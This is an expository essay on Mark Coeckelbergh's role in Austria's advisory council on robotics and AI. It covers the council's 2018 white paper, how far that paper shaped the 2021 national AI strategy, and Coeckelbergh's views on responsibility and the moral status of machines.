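# Mark Coeckelbergh on the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence

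## The council, its mandate and Coeckelbergh's seat on it

The Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (ACRAI) was an advisory body that the Austrian Federal Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology (BMVIT) created in 2017. Its nine members, most of them academics, advised the minister on the possible effects of robots and AI on the country and how policy should respond. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, was a member. The council's first written statement, a white paper, came out in German with an English summary in November 2018. All nine members jointly endorsed it. No known record shows who wrote which passage, so crediting Coeckelbergh with a particular idea in it is an inference.

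Coeckelbergh, born in 1975, took a first degree in political science at Leuven, then moved to Britain to study philosophy and finished a doctorate at Birmingham in 2003. According to the CV in the University of Vienna's *Mark Coeckelbergh*, he also worked in a mechanical engineering department at Bath and at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre. He taught at Maastricht and Twente, ran a Dutch centre for ethics and technology from 2012 to 2014, and became a professor at De Montfort University in Leicester. In December 2015 he took up the chair of philosophy of media and technology in Vienna and kept the Leicester post part-time. By then robot ethics was one of his main subjects. He had co-chaired the robot ethics committee of an international engineers' society and worked on DREAM, a European project on robot-assisted therapy for children with autism. When the ministry appointed him, he was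 president of the international Society for Philosophy and Technology.

### The launch at Alpbach

The ministry presented the council (Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz) at the European Forum Alpbach, a conference of politicians, researchers and business people held every August in a Tyrolean village. The preamble to the council's white paper, *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* (2018), mentions the presentation but gives no day. It was probably 24 August 2017. On that date the minister, the Social Democrat Jörg Leichtfried, shared a stage with two of the council's members, Sabine Köszegi and Martina Mara, in a session listed in the forum's programme as *The robots are coming. Be (not) afraid!* The blurb included the questions of who decides where robots will replace people and whether the Austrian economy would suffer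 if the country resisted. The same day, an institute at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, announced that its head, Andreas Kugi, had joined the ministry's "Rat für Robotik".

The council was first called the "Council for Robotics", a name several CVs still use. It formally constituted itself on 24 October 2017, and by the time of the white paper its name also included artificial intelligence.

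Along with short biographies of the members, the ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Innovation und Technologie) published a factsheet, *Akzeptanz von Robotern*, with results from a survey by the polling institute SORA. SORA interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 people aged 16 and over, half by telephone and half online. Of these, 26% agreed strongly that Austria needs a comprehensive strategy for dealing with robots, and 41% agreed fairly strongly. Another 18% agreed a little, 7% did not agree at all, and the rest did not know.

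This is rather weak evidence of public demand. People can agree that a country needs a "comprehensive strategy" without committing to anything, and the ministry had just picked the people who were to help it with one. The more specific answers in the same factsheet are more informative. About 61% of respondents felt enthusiastic or confident about robots in everyday life. Among the 547 who were in work, only 36% felt that way about robots at the workplace, and 54% were worried or annoyed. Yet only 27% of those in work thought a robot could do large parts of their own job. Two thirds of the whole sample wanted the law to settle which jobs robots may take over from people, which is a more concrete demand than a strategy.

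Attitudes to robots in care depended heavily on the task. Some 69% would let a robot support them while walking and 66% would let one take their blood pressure, but only 22% would accept an injection from one. On a topic close to Coeckelbergh's research, 16% expected robots to have feelings and human traits within twenty years, while three quarters agreed little or not at all with that prediction.

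### What the council could and could not do

The white paper prints the council's mandate in full, in three points. Under the first, the council was to identify and discuss the opportunities, risks and challenges that arise from robots, autonomous systems and AI at the technological, economic, social and legal levels.

Under the second, it was to give the ministry's own work in this area a strategic frame by formulating guiding principles. These had to cover at least the following:

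- economic conditions that promote innovation, make use of the technology's potential and keep Austrian industry competitive;
- legal conditions that make robots and AI safe for people and society and that comply with EU law;
- measures to recognise possible harms in time and to cushion or prevent them;
- public activities that inform people about the technology and respond responsibly to their fears.

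Under the third point, the council was to regularly give the minister recommendations for action and proposals for implementation based on the principles.

The mandate does not mention ethics by name. Its clauses on harms and fears come closest, and a council of engineers, lawyers and economists could have fulfilled both without a philosopher. The members gave their white paper a chapter on ethics as the council's guiding principle, although the ministry's instructions did not require one. It is not known whether Coeckelbergh pressed for this.

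By November 2018 the ministry itself talked about the council in ethical terms. After a change of government, Norbert Hofer of the right-wing Freedom Party had replaced Leichtfried as minister and kept the council on. In a parliamentary debate on 22 November 2018, Hofer (2018) mentioned that the white paper had been presented that morning and called the council important because so many ethical and social questions needed answers. His first example was jobs, including which ones will still exist and what will happen to driving schools once cars drive themselves. He urged particular caution about robots in nursing care because, he said, a robot could never replace human empathy. He also raised the question of how people might react to machines with humanlike faces, which is a standard kind of question in robot ethics. These remarks are thin evidence of what Hofer wanted from the council, but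 they do show that he was willing to present its work as his own ministry's, even though a minister from a rival party had founded it.

The white paper describes the council as an advisory organ set up by the ministry. The council had no power to make decisions, and nothing in its mandate obliged the minister to follow its advice or even to reply. Its recommendations were open to everyone with a stake in the matter, in politics, business, research and society at large, so a minister could ignore them but not keep them secret. The members also claimed the right to speak up without being asked where they saw a need, and they sought to work with related bodies, including the national bioethics commission and a separate council on autonomous driving.

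The mandate refers to a frame for the transport ministry's own activities, but the white paper proposes cornerstones for an Austrian strategy. The paper covers work, training, law and public debate, much of which lay with other ministries. The minister the council advised could not have acted alone on its advice about those subjects, which matters for judging the council's influence.

### The nine members

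The preamble lists the members and their posts as they stood in November 2018.

| Member | Post | What the member brought |
|---|---|---|
| Sabine Köszegi (chair) | Professor of labour science and organisation, TU Wien | Work science |
| Matthias Scheutz (deputy chair) | Professor of cognitive and computer science, Tufts University, Massachusetts | Human-robot interaction |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Professor of philosophy of media and technology, University of Vienna | Philosophy of technology |
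| Corinna Engelhardt-Nowitzki | Head of industrial engineering, University of Applied Sciences Technikum Wien | Production engineering |
| Franz Höller | Chief technology officer, KEBA AG, Linz | Industry |
| Sylvia Kuba | Head of the digitalisation programme, Chamber of Labour, Vienna | Employees' interests |
| Andreas Kugi | Professor of complex dynamical systems, TU Wien | Automation and control engineering |
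| Martina Mara | Professor of robot psychology, Johannes Kepler University Linz | Psychology |
| Erich Schweighofer | Associate professor, University of Vienna | Law, especially the law of information technology |

Seven of the nine members came from universities or a university of applied sciences. The other two came from labour and business, as is usual in Austria. Kuba was from the Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents employees, and Höller was from a manufacturer of automation equipment. The ministry's factsheet of August 2017 had named eight people and reserved the ninth seat for an expert from the Federation of Austrian Industries. Höller presumably filled it, although the white paper lists him only by his job.

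Some of the academics also had practical experience. Kugi had research partnerships with more than forty companies and was inventor or co-inventor on 93 patents. Schweighofer had worked for the European Commission for five years. When the ministry appointed Mara, she was running a research group at the Ars Electronica Futurelab, the laboratory of an art and technology centre in Linz, where she studied how to design robots that people would not find threatening.

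Coeckelbergh was the only member with a chair in philosophy, but the other members' biographies suggest that not everything philosophical the council produced came from him. Scheutz had studied philosophy and computer engineering in Vienna before going into cognitive science. Köszegi was working on social robots with philosophers during the council's first eight months or so. Her curriculum vitae, Köszegi (2025), in *CV*, lists her as a research fellow at the Research Unit for Robophilosophy in Aarhus, Denmark, from October 2017 to June 2018. (Robophilosophy is the philosophical study of robots that people interact with socially.) A member who wanted to raise questions about responsibility or the humanlike appearance of machines would have found at least three colleagues who already worked on such questions.

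Köszegi, the council's chair, and Coeckelbergh were both also members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), the 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed in 2018 to advise it on AI. They were already on the Austrian council by then and served on both bodies for about two years, during which the council wrote its white paper.

### When the council ended

The best evidence for when Coeckelbergh's membership ended is his own list of advisory posts, *policy advising*, which gives 2017 to 2021 for the Austrian council and 2018 to 2020 for the EU expert group. Köszegi's CV, dated May 2025, also gives 2017 to 2021 for her time as chair. Since both their terms ended in 2021, the council as a whole probably stopped that year, rather than Coeckelbergh alone leaving it. TU Wien's *Sabine Theresia Köszegi* also refers to her chairing of the council in the past tense.

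No official notice dissolving the council has been found, so the month in which it ended is unknown, as is how it ended. The ministry may have closed it, let the members' terms run out, or stopped calling meetings.

Other biographies seem to contradict the 2021 date, mostly because they are old. The University of Vienna CV gives the open-ended entry "2017 ─", but it also lists *AI Ethics*, published in 2020, as forthcoming, so it was compiled while Coeckelbergh still held the seat. European Forum Alpbach's short CV, *Mark Coeckelbergh*, has no entries after 2017. A second University of Vienna profile, *Mark Coeckelbergh* on his research group's website, includes a book from 2024 and still describes him as a current member of the "Rat für Robotik". But it also describes him as a current member of the EU expert group, which by his own dating he had left in 2020. Someone evidently added the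 new books without updating the committees. His current biography, *Bio*, mentions the Austrian council as part of his advisory experience but gives no dates.

Coeckelbergh and Köszegi refer to the same council but name its ministry differently. Coeckelbergh lists the ministry as the climate ministry, while Köszegi uses its earlier name, the transport ministry. Since April 2025 it has been the Federal Ministry for Innovation, Mobility and Infrastructure.

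Austria's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof) examined the federal administration's use of AI between March and June 2024. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), its report, lists seven main national bodies concerned with the subject, and the council is not among them. This would be odd if the council had still been meeting, but the list covered only the bodies that the auditors considered important, and the report does not discuss what happened to the council.

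Two bodies on the list took over similar work, although no source calls either of them the council's successor. At the end of 2021 the government set up the AI Policy Forum, a working group in which officials from all the ministries coordinate the national AI strategy. It spans the whole government, as the council did not, but has no seats for outside academics. In 2024 parliament passed a law creating the Advisory Board for Artificial Intelligence (KI-Beirat), which has eleven members and advises the whole federal government and the broadcasting and telecoms regulator. According to the Rechnungshof, the law lists ethics, which the 2017 mandate had not mentioned, first among the fields from which the board's members may come.

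Köszegi sits on the new board. Coeckelbergh continued to advise the old council's parent ministry through its Advisory Council on Automated Mobility, which he had joined in 2020 while still a member of the robotics council.

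## What the 2018 white paper recommended and what became of it

The white paper by the Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz opens with a summary of twelve recommendations under three English headings, with five under Smart Governance, five under Smart Innovation and two under Smart Regulation. The members called the paper provisional, a first impetus for an Austrian strategy that did not yet exist.

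In April 2018, the European Commission called for a competitive AI industry, wide use of AI across the economy, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The council adopted these general aims for Austria without reservation. Its own contribution was mostly advice on how a small, high-wage country should pursue them.

### Smart Governance

The council advised the government to develop its strategy in small steps rather than write a master plan. It argued that nobody could have complete information about the present and future of such a fast-moving technology, so long-term planning on that basis was impossible. It recommended starting with measures that promised quick results or prevented urgent harm, monitoring research and technology continuously, and revising the strategy as the government learned. The council called this "strategizing". It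 wanted "institutionalised" feedback loops but did not name an institution to run them or say how often the government should revise its plans.

The case for small steps rests partly on the poor record of AI forecasts. The council summarised research on predictions made between 1950 and 2012, which found that experts' predictions did not converge and showed no sign of being more accurate than those of laypeople. Forecasters also tended to expect the big advances to be 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast. The council took this as a warning against rash predictions that stir up needless fear and unjustified scepticism. But if experts cannot forecast AI, their reassuring predictions are just as unreliable.

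The council also judged that general intelligence, the human ability to understand and solve new kinds of problems, was not yet attainable with the technologies and algorithms known in 2018. It wrote that learning systems such as AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, could outperform people, but only within narrow limits. Because this was a judgement about existing methods and not a forecast, it was consistent with the council's own warning. By late 2026 the description of these systems as narrow was out of date, because the same general-purpose model could prove new theorems and finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

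The most questionable part of Smart Governance is the role it gives to citizens. The council wanted them to take part in developing the strategy and offered as a model the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI that the Université de Montréal drew up with the help of public workshops. In the English summary, however, the council justified participation as a way "to inform, educate and increase public acceptance", which is a different aim from letting people decide.

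Suppose a group of citizens learns how care robots work, discusses them for several weekends and concludes that robots should not give injections. This is quite possible, since few respondents in the ministry's 2017 survey would have accepted an injection from a robot. The exercise would have failed if the aim was to increase acceptance of robots, but it would have worked if the aim was to let citizens decide, and the government would know what they want.

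Elsewhere the council gave citizens a larger role. It listed democracy and co-determination among its principles and wanted a public debate on how to divide paid and unpaid work between people and machines. But its concrete proposals, an interactive website and trips to research laboratories for kindergartens and schools, would inform people without giving them a say. The council left other forms of participation for later.

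The white paper also attributed much of the public's fear to ignorance. It argued that most people do not understand the technology, and that science fiction and thin media coverage allow anxiety to grow. This explanation fits badly with the chapter on society and law, where the council gave good reasons for people's fear of being categorised by algorithms. Learning more about such systems could well make a sensible person more worried.

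### Smart Innovation

The council thought that Austria had excellent specialists but no overall strategy with a clear vision. Because the country's research community is small and short of money and staff, the council advised against measuring Austria against China, the United States, Japan or Germany. It recommended working within international networks and looking for niches, building on fields where both Austrian researchers and Austrian companies were already strong. The council asked for "significant" public investment but did not propose a sum or name the niches.

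In the white paper, the council recommended that the government choose early use cases as soon as possible. These would be applications that could bring quick results and from which researchers, companies and politicians could learn. The lessons would shape the rules for public funding and innovation policy. For sensitive applications, where the risks were high or nobody could yet assess the consequences, the council proposed sandboxes and testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out a technology before it goes into general use.

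In one of the council's technical examples, a neural network trained to recognise traffic signs may fail to recognise a stop sign if someone puts a sticker on it. Controlled testing matters because engineers can discover this on a closed test track without hurting anyone.

The proposal works less well for software that makes decisions about people. The white paper's glossary defines a sandbox as an isolated area in which no measure affects the outside environment. A test track for cars can meet that definition, but a trial of a program that ranks real job applicants cannot, because the program's mistakes may keep someone from getting a job. Developers could test the program on old applications, but that would not show how employers would use the rankings.

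The council gave most of its figures in the chapter on work. It first cited a much-quoted study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that almost half of all jobs were at risk of automation. The council considered this too high because such models do not separate individual tasks from whole occupations. For example, a program can enter a bookkeeper's figures, but the bookkeeper may also advise clients and settle disputes. A model that treats bookkeeping as a single unit can count the whole job as lost even if much of it would remain.

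The council compared this estimate with two lower ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considered about 14% of jobs at risk. The Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna expected 9% of jobs in Austria to be automated.

A job can survive and still change a great deal, so these numbers are less reassuring than they look. The OECD also saw a high probability that the way people work would change greatly in about 32% of jobs. A World Economic Forum report on companies' expectations for 2018 to 2022 suggested that 54% of employees would need some retraining. Of all employees, 25% would need less than three months and 19% would need more than six months, including 10% who would need over a year. The council concluded that Austria, too, urgently needed retraining, though it had no Austrian figures for this.

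The white paper was less definite about which workers would be affected. It predicted that machines would take over simple physical work in particular, but noted that automation of clerical work in banks and retail was already well advanced. Following the economist David Autor, it said that total employment might remain stable while jobs split into demanding ones and simple manual ones that machines could not do or that were not worth automating.

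Assistance systems might keep people with few qualifications in work, or they might make that work more precarious. The council's example was the taxi driver who no longer needs to know the city because of satellite navigation. The council therefore called for measures against precarious employment as well as retraining, and it wanted employers to draw on their workers' experience when redesigning jobs.

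### Smart Regulation

Under the white paper's third heading, the council recommended that Austria review its ethical and legal framework and add rules where necessary, in close coordination with the European Commission. It also called for tools to certify and audit robots and AI systems.

The best argument for audits comes from the council's discussion of predictive analytics, the use of statistical patterns in past data to predict future events. The council saw great economic potential in predicting sales or the wear of machine parts, and it expected earlier and more accurate diagnosis of some cancers. It was concerned about using predictions about people to make decisions about them. It noted that authorities in the United States were using programs to predict whether offenders would reoffend, which can affect sentencing. Some companies were using AI to infer applicants' personalities from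 video interviews and biographical details. Others used predictions to decide who should get insurance or a small loan.

If the past data reflect prejudice against a group, the program can reproduce it. Often nobody can tell how much weight the program gave each factor, so a rejected applicant cannot find out whether this happened. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions with serious consequences, but it allows exceptions for contracts, consent and statutory rules. The council also believed that the law's right to an explanation did not require anyone to disclose the algorithm.

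Audits are a sensible remedy because an auditor with access to the system could check what the applicant cannot. But the council did not say who should carry them out, which systems would need them or what should happen to a system that failed. It wanted the tools developed at the European level, which left the Austrian government with little to do on its own.

### The government's strategy of 2021

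The Austrian government published its AI strategy, Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030 (AIM AT 2030), three years after the white paper. By then the transport ministry had become the climate ministry (BMK). According to BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), more than 160 experts took part in the work. The strategy aims to use AI for the common good, make Austria an internationally recognised place for AI research and innovation, and keep its economy competitive.

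The government credited the council twice in the main text, once for its description of AI systems as "autonomous cognitive systems" and once for laying foundations for the national discussion of ethical principles. Neither credit is for a policy proposal, and the government did not cite the council in its passages on sandboxes, retraining or auditing. However, the white paper is the first item in the list of sources, and it has much in common with the government's text.

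| Subject | The council, 2018 | The government, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Small steps, monitoring and feedback loops | An "agile" strategy with regular evaluation and updates |
| Citizens | Broad participation in developing the strategy | Public dialogue and participation in carrying it out |
| Research | Public investment in niches | Strategic niches; examine a separate funding programme for AI |
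| Trials | Sandboxes and testbeds for sensitive uses | Examine real-world laboratories in strategic areas |
| Work | Retraining, and close observation of changes | Retraining; examine an observatory for the effects of AI |
| Law | Review existing rules; develop certification and auditing tools | Review existing rules; help shape EU certification; examine concepts for auditing |

The closest match is in the method: both the council and BMK rejected a "großer Wurf", roughly a grand design produced in one go. They both put the phrase in quotation marks and gave the speed of technological change as a reason. Since the government cited the white paper elsewhere, someone involved in the drafting had probably read this passage. But the phrase is a common German idiom, and borrowing it would not prove that the council had changed anyone's mind.

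The other similarities are weaker evidence, because the council and the government drew on the same European debate. The Commission had asked member states to carry out its coordinated plan for AI at national level, and in April 2021 it proposed the law that became the AI Act. The government tied its certification plans to that proposal and also relied on the EU expert group (AI HLEG), on which Coeckelbergh and Köszegi both sat. An idea in the white paper could have reached the strategy directly, through the EU, or from someone who had never read the council's work.

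The transport ministry also had its own plans. In 2018 it and the digital ministry published a brochure, BMIMI's *AIM AT 2030* (BMIMI is the abbreviation of the transport ministry's current name), which already used the strategy's later title. Ministry staff and outside researchers wrote it and did not mention the council. They named research, training, the labour market, ethics and legal certainty as fields for policy, and they expected a public dialogue to dispel reservations that might slow the spread of AI. The council was therefore not alone in wanting to use public discussion to win acceptance. It is unclear whether the brochure or the white paper came out first.

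The government's version of the sandbox, the *Reallabor* or real-world laboratory, also differed from the council's. It let companies test a technology under real conditions within a limited area, period or group of users. This could include technologies that general law did not yet allow, and legislators could use the results to write better rules. The *Reallabor* is almost the opposite of the isolated area in the council's glossary, and it deals better with the problem of software that affects real people.

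The council had recommended involving citizens in developing the strategy, but BMK did not follow this advice. Experts and other stakeholders helped write the strategy, and the government promised broad citizen participation in carrying it out. The government still hoped that participation would increase acceptance, but it involved the public after ministers had set the goals.

Many of the commitments that resemble the council's proposals are promises to examine an idea, which a ministry can keep without acting on it. The government did fund AI through a €7 million call in 2021 for AI projects with environmental benefits and €4 million in business support over 2020 and 2021, but it did not link either to the council.

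The council's demonstrated influence on the strategy is therefore small, limited to part of a definition and an acknowledged role in the debate on ethics. It plausibly influenced the step-by-step method too, but its other proposals only resemble parts of the strategy. Drafts or minutes might show more, but none have come to light. The main text does not name the 160 experts, so it is not clear whether any council members were among them.

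### Calls for a new strategy

The government followed up with an implementation plan, BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz Umsetzungsplan 2024* (2024). It groups its measures under research and business, education, public administration, and governance. It also has sections on monitoring progress and continuous updating, so it provides, at least on paper, for the kind of feedback loop the council had wanted.

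On 7 October 2024 Austria's research council (FORWIT) and the AI Advisory Board (KI-Beirat) issued a joint recommendation to the next government, *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung*. They called for a complete reworking of AIM AT 2030 to take account of new developments such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They recommended that all the ministries then help draw up a concrete implementation plan.

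The government had designed the strategy to adapt as the technology changed, yet after three years two of the country's main advisory bodies thought it needed a complete overhaul. The council's argument that nobody could plan far ahead had held up well, but the government had apparently not revised its plans fast enough to benefit from it.

The other recommendations were more practical than the white paper. The two bodies asked for a state secretariat for digitalisation and an independent national centre of expertise with enough computing power for schools, companies and public offices. They also wanted global AI companies to open research sites in Austria, as some had done in Zurich and Munich. They wanted to put opportunities first, with risks "addressed accordingly". In FORWIT's *AI*, an English account of the recommendation, the research council's chair, Thomas Henzinger, asked for the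 AI Act to be applied without excessive restrictions.

The joint recommendation does not mention the robotics council. Köszegi, the council's former chair, belongs to the AI Advisory Board, but only the chairs of the two bodies signed the text, so her part in it is unknown. The Austrian Economic Chamber (WKO) writes in an undated position paper that the federal government is revising the 2021 strategy.

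The council called the white paper its first written statement, and its mandate required regular advice, but no second statement has been found. The council may have advised ministers in person or published texts that are now hard to find. But when the government credited the council in 2021, the white paper was the only council work it cited, which suggests that the council had published nothing later of similar weight.

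## Responsibility, moral status and Coeckelbergh's part in the text

The chapters of the white paper are unsigned. The imprint names only the council as editor. The publication database of Johannes Kepler University Linz, where Martina Mara teaches, lists all nine council members as editors and gives no authors. This is normal for an advisory body that wants to present a joint position, but it means that identifying Coeckelbergh's contribution requires comparing the ideas in the text with his.

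The bibliography includes a 2011 chapter by Matthias Scheutz on the dangers of one-sided emotional bonds with social robots, and a 2015 article that Mara co-wrote on why humanlike machines often seem eerie. It contains nothing by Coeckelbergh, although he had been publishing on the moral status of robots for years. He may have contributed little to the passages related to his research, or he may have chosen not to cite himself.

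### Values and principles

On ethical questions, the council appealed to generally accepted principles rather than a particular moral theory. It listed human rights (including dignity, privacy and social rights), fairness, inclusion, solidarity with weaker members of society, democracy, non-discrimination, personal, social and shared responsibility, and any other values customary in Austria and Europe.

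Few people would object to this list, but it gives little guidance when the values conflict because the council did not rank them. For example, a camera that detects falls can protect a frail person living alone but also intrudes on that person's privacy, and both concerns are on the list.

The council was more definite about method. It endorsed "responsible innovation" and "ethically aligned design", in which developers consider ethical questions and involve the people affected while they are still designing a product. Coeckelbergh, whose chair in Leicester was in technology and social responsibility, held similar views. In *"Robot Ethics" Is Not an Oxymoron*, a Social Trends Institute interview from around the end of 2017, he complained that philosophers and policymakers often arrive too late with their principles and laws. He wanted ethical reflection to be part of innovation, and he called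 everyone a stakeholder in technology. But these ideas were already common in European research policy, and the council cited other scholars for them.

The council then set out five principles for an Austrian strategy:

1. Developers and users must respect the ethical principles and values of the European Union. Where technically possible and helpful for protecting people, they should make an AI system's decisions understandable to those affected.
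2. The technology must be safe, both mechanically and against attacks on its software. People should also feel safe with it.
3. Responsibility stays with humans.
4. Technology must serve human needs and must not force people to adapt to it in degrading ways. Developers should consider its effects on work, the economy and the environment early on.
5. Citizens should take part in debating basic questions, such as how AI may affect democracy.

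For the first principle, the council mentioned two techniques under discussion at the time. An "ethical black box" would store a system's algorithms and its rules for ethical decisions, so that someone could later reconstruct what happened. With a counterfactual explanation, a person learns what would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that the program would have approved the loan if they had earned €300 more a month, without revealing how the program works.

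### Why responsibility stays with humans

The Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz began its argument for the third principle by observing that robots and AI systems are becoming more intelligent while their moral status is still unclear. It then asked whether they could be moral agents in a practical sense, though not in the philosophical one. Such an agent would be able and entitled to make ethical decisions itself.

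The council did not answer this question. It argued that people are handing over more decisions to machines and therefore need a clear moral and legal framework that settles who is responsible for what. It wrote that, in any case, machines cannot and should not take on moral responsibility, so humans must ultimately keep it.

One can leave open whether a machine can make ethical decisions and still be certain that it cannot be responsible for them, because something can make a decision without being responsible for it. A guide dog, for example, learns to disobey its owner's command to cross the road when a car is coming. Its decision can save a life, but if the dog gets it wrong, people don't blame it as they would blame a person. They ask whether the trainer or the owner made a mistake.

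The weaker part of the argument is the step from machines to humans. If a machine cannot be responsible, it does not follow that some person is. The trainer and the owner may both have done everything right, and nobody may have had enough control over what the machine did. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap". The council's conclusion therefore works better as a demand that governments and companies make sure someone always has to answer for the machine.

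The council added, however, that human responsibility must not be used to justify building autonomous machines without ethical controls. It recommended building algorithms and other computational safeguards for ethical behaviour into a machine's architecture, to minimise the harm the machine might do.

### A self-driving car at a stop sign

One of the council's examples of an ethical decision is a self-driving car that ignores a stop sign to avoid a rear-end collision. Unlike a car fooled by a sticker, it recognises the sign, and there is a good reason to disobey it. The council also mentioned the more famous dilemma in which a crash is unavoidable and the car must choose between its passengers and other road users. The stop sign is arguably the more useful example, because most people would agree on what a good driver should do.

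Suppose a lorry is coming up too fast behind the car. The junction looks empty, so the car breaks the traffic law and drives through, giving the lorry room to stop. That was the right decision. Now suppose the car's sensors missed a cyclist, and the car injures her. Who is responsible for her injury?

The rules the council described in its legal chapter apply to the example, though the council did not work through it there. Under the law in 2018, a court had to attribute the unlawful conduct to a person. An error by the autonomous system did not count as unlawful conduct in itself. The council named four people to whom a court could attribute the conduct. The misconduct in the table is only illustrative.

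| Person | What they might have done wrong |
|---|---|
| Keeper, who runs the car | Neglected to maintain the sensors |
| Owner, if different, such as a leasing company | Handed over a car it knew to be faulty |
| User | Turned on automatic driving where the instructions forbid it |
| Manufacturer | Tested the sensors too little or wrote a bad rule for passing stop signs |

If none of them did anything wrong, a purely fault-based law would leave the cyclist without compensation. The council wanted more specific rules and standards without changing the basic principles of the law of damages. It suggested stricter maintenance duties and more use of strict liability and product liability. Under strict liability, someone pays for the harm a dangerous thing causes even if they were not at fault. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. Either could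 get the cyclist compensated, though whoever paid would not necessarily be to blame.

Criminal law is harder to adapt because punishment normally requires fault. The council expected autonomous systems to reduce the user's duty of care and increase the duties of the manufacturer and the keeper. It warned that in some cases nobody might be criminally responsible, and suggested corporate liability (*Verbandsverantwortlichkeit*) as a possible remedy.

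For example, one team at the manufacturer may have chosen the sensor, another written the rule about stop signs, and a third approved the tests. Perhaps no single employee was careless enough to be convicted, but the company never checked how the parts worked together. Corporate liability would let a court punish the company for this. If the company had also taken every reasonable precaution, the court could not punish it either, but then it is doubtful that anyone deserves punishment.

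The council translated *Verbandsverantwortlichkeit* (corporate liability) as "shared responsibility", which is confusing because that phrase usually means that several parties each bear part of the responsibility. Under corporate liability, the company itself is liable.

The council also considered whether robots should become legal persons. It did not think the question was urgent but wanted to keep it open while legislators worked on rules for using robots. This is compatible with its view that machines cannot be morally responsible. A company can own property and pay damages without having a conscience, and the law could in principle treat a robot the same way. The council did not discuss the danger that a manufacturer could let a robot with little money be held liable in its place.

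Erich Schweighofer, the council's legal scholar, probably contributed more to the legal passage than Coeckelbergh did. The council based its summary of the problems on a 2018 article in a German law journal.

### Which humans, and answerable to whom?

In *AI Ethics for Real Scenarios Leave Sci Fi for the Movies*, a Social Trends Institute interview probably from 2021, Coeckelbergh agreed with the council's main conclusion that responsibility should always rest with humans. He said this was in line with the recommendations of both the council and the EU expert group, but called it "the easy part of the answer". The harder question is which humans are responsible, since many people work on a piece of software over a long time.

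Coeckelbergh examined this question in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019). He started with the view, which goes back to Aristotle, that people are responsible for an action if they have enough control over it and know what they are doing. He assumed that AI systems cannot meet these two conditions because they lack free will and awareness. Unlike the council, he stated that this was an assumption, and left open whether it rests on the nature of machines or on social convention.

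One of his examples was the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Those who might be responsible included the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the user, the pedestrian and the state regulator. The difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many parties is known as the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh added a problem of "many things", because a crash may result from the way a sensor interacts with software that a different company made. Some of the code may also be so old that nobody can trace who wrote it.

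The council wanted a framework that would settle responsibilities unambiguously, but Coeckelbergh gave reasons to doubt that this is easy. Even when responsibility is distributed, someone still has to decide how much each party bears, and every party has an interest in playing down its own role. In the cyclist's case, the manufacturer could blame the sensor's supplier, who could blame the software. The white paper lists who might be responsible but hardly discusses this difficulty.

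The other half of his argument concerns the people to whom someone is responsible, whom he called "responsibility patients". A judge who relies on a program's prediction that an offender will reoffend owes the offender an explanation. If the judge cannot give one, having a human make the final decision is not enough. For Coeckelbergh, technical tools for explaining AI matter mainly because they help people explain their decisions to each other.

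This is close to the council's demand that AI decisions be understandable to those affected, though the council focused more on the system and did not say who should do the explaining. The resemblance is weak evidence that Coeckelbergh wrote the passage, because explainable AI was already a popular subject in 2018. His paper also came out eleven months after the white paper, so his work on the council may have influenced his paper rather than the reverse.

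The council hoped to reduce unethical behaviour by building safeguards into machines, but Coeckelbergh thought that self-driving cars might face tragic dilemmas with no correct answer, which neither engineers nor moral theories could resolve. He wanted developers to discuss these dilemmas openly with the public in advance.

Coeckelbergh and his Vienna colleague Loh (2020) took a more radical view in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, arguing that the traditional concept of responsibility is no longer sufficient. They described it as having five elements, all of which are present in the cyclist's case. A manufacturer (the subject) answers for a badly tested sensor (the object) to a court (the authority), on behalf of the cyclist (the addressee) and under liability law (the criteria). Problems arise when an element is missing, for example because nobody can identify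 a suitable subject.

Drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, they proposed starting with the addressee. People would first respond to the cyclist and her needs, and look for someone to blame later. They also suggested that the addressee might be an animal or even a machine, but were unsure whether a machine could itself be responsible.

The white paper contains nothing like this approach, which would have been hard to turn into policy. A court has to decide who must pay, and Coeckelbergh and Loh admitted that an ethics based on personal encounters does not easily scale up to large groups. They said they were exploring the approach more than defending it.

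### The moral status of machines

The council remarked that the moral status of machines is unclear, even though they are becoming more intelligent. This suggests that intelligence could give a machine moral status, and that further research might settle the matter. Coeckelbergh had criticised this way of thinking for years, most fully in his book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012).

On what Coeckelbergh calls the properties approach, a robot has moral status if it has a certain property, such as the ability to suffer. Coeckelbergh (2013) raised two doubts about this approach in *The Moral Standing of Machines*. Nobody can directly observe whether another being suffers or is conscious, and nobody can be certain which properties confer moral status.

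He also pointed out that people's behaviour often does not match their beliefs. Elderly people who use Paro, a care robot in the shape of a baby seal, may stroke it and talk to it as they would to a pet, although people with robot pets usually know that these are machines. On the properties approach, this is a mistake, but Coeckelbergh thought it should be taken seriously as moral experience. In his relational account, moral status comes from the relations between people and other beings, and depends on how those beings appear to people in a particular culture and situation. He did not conclude that robots deserve moral status, but he thought that calling them just machines does not settle the question.

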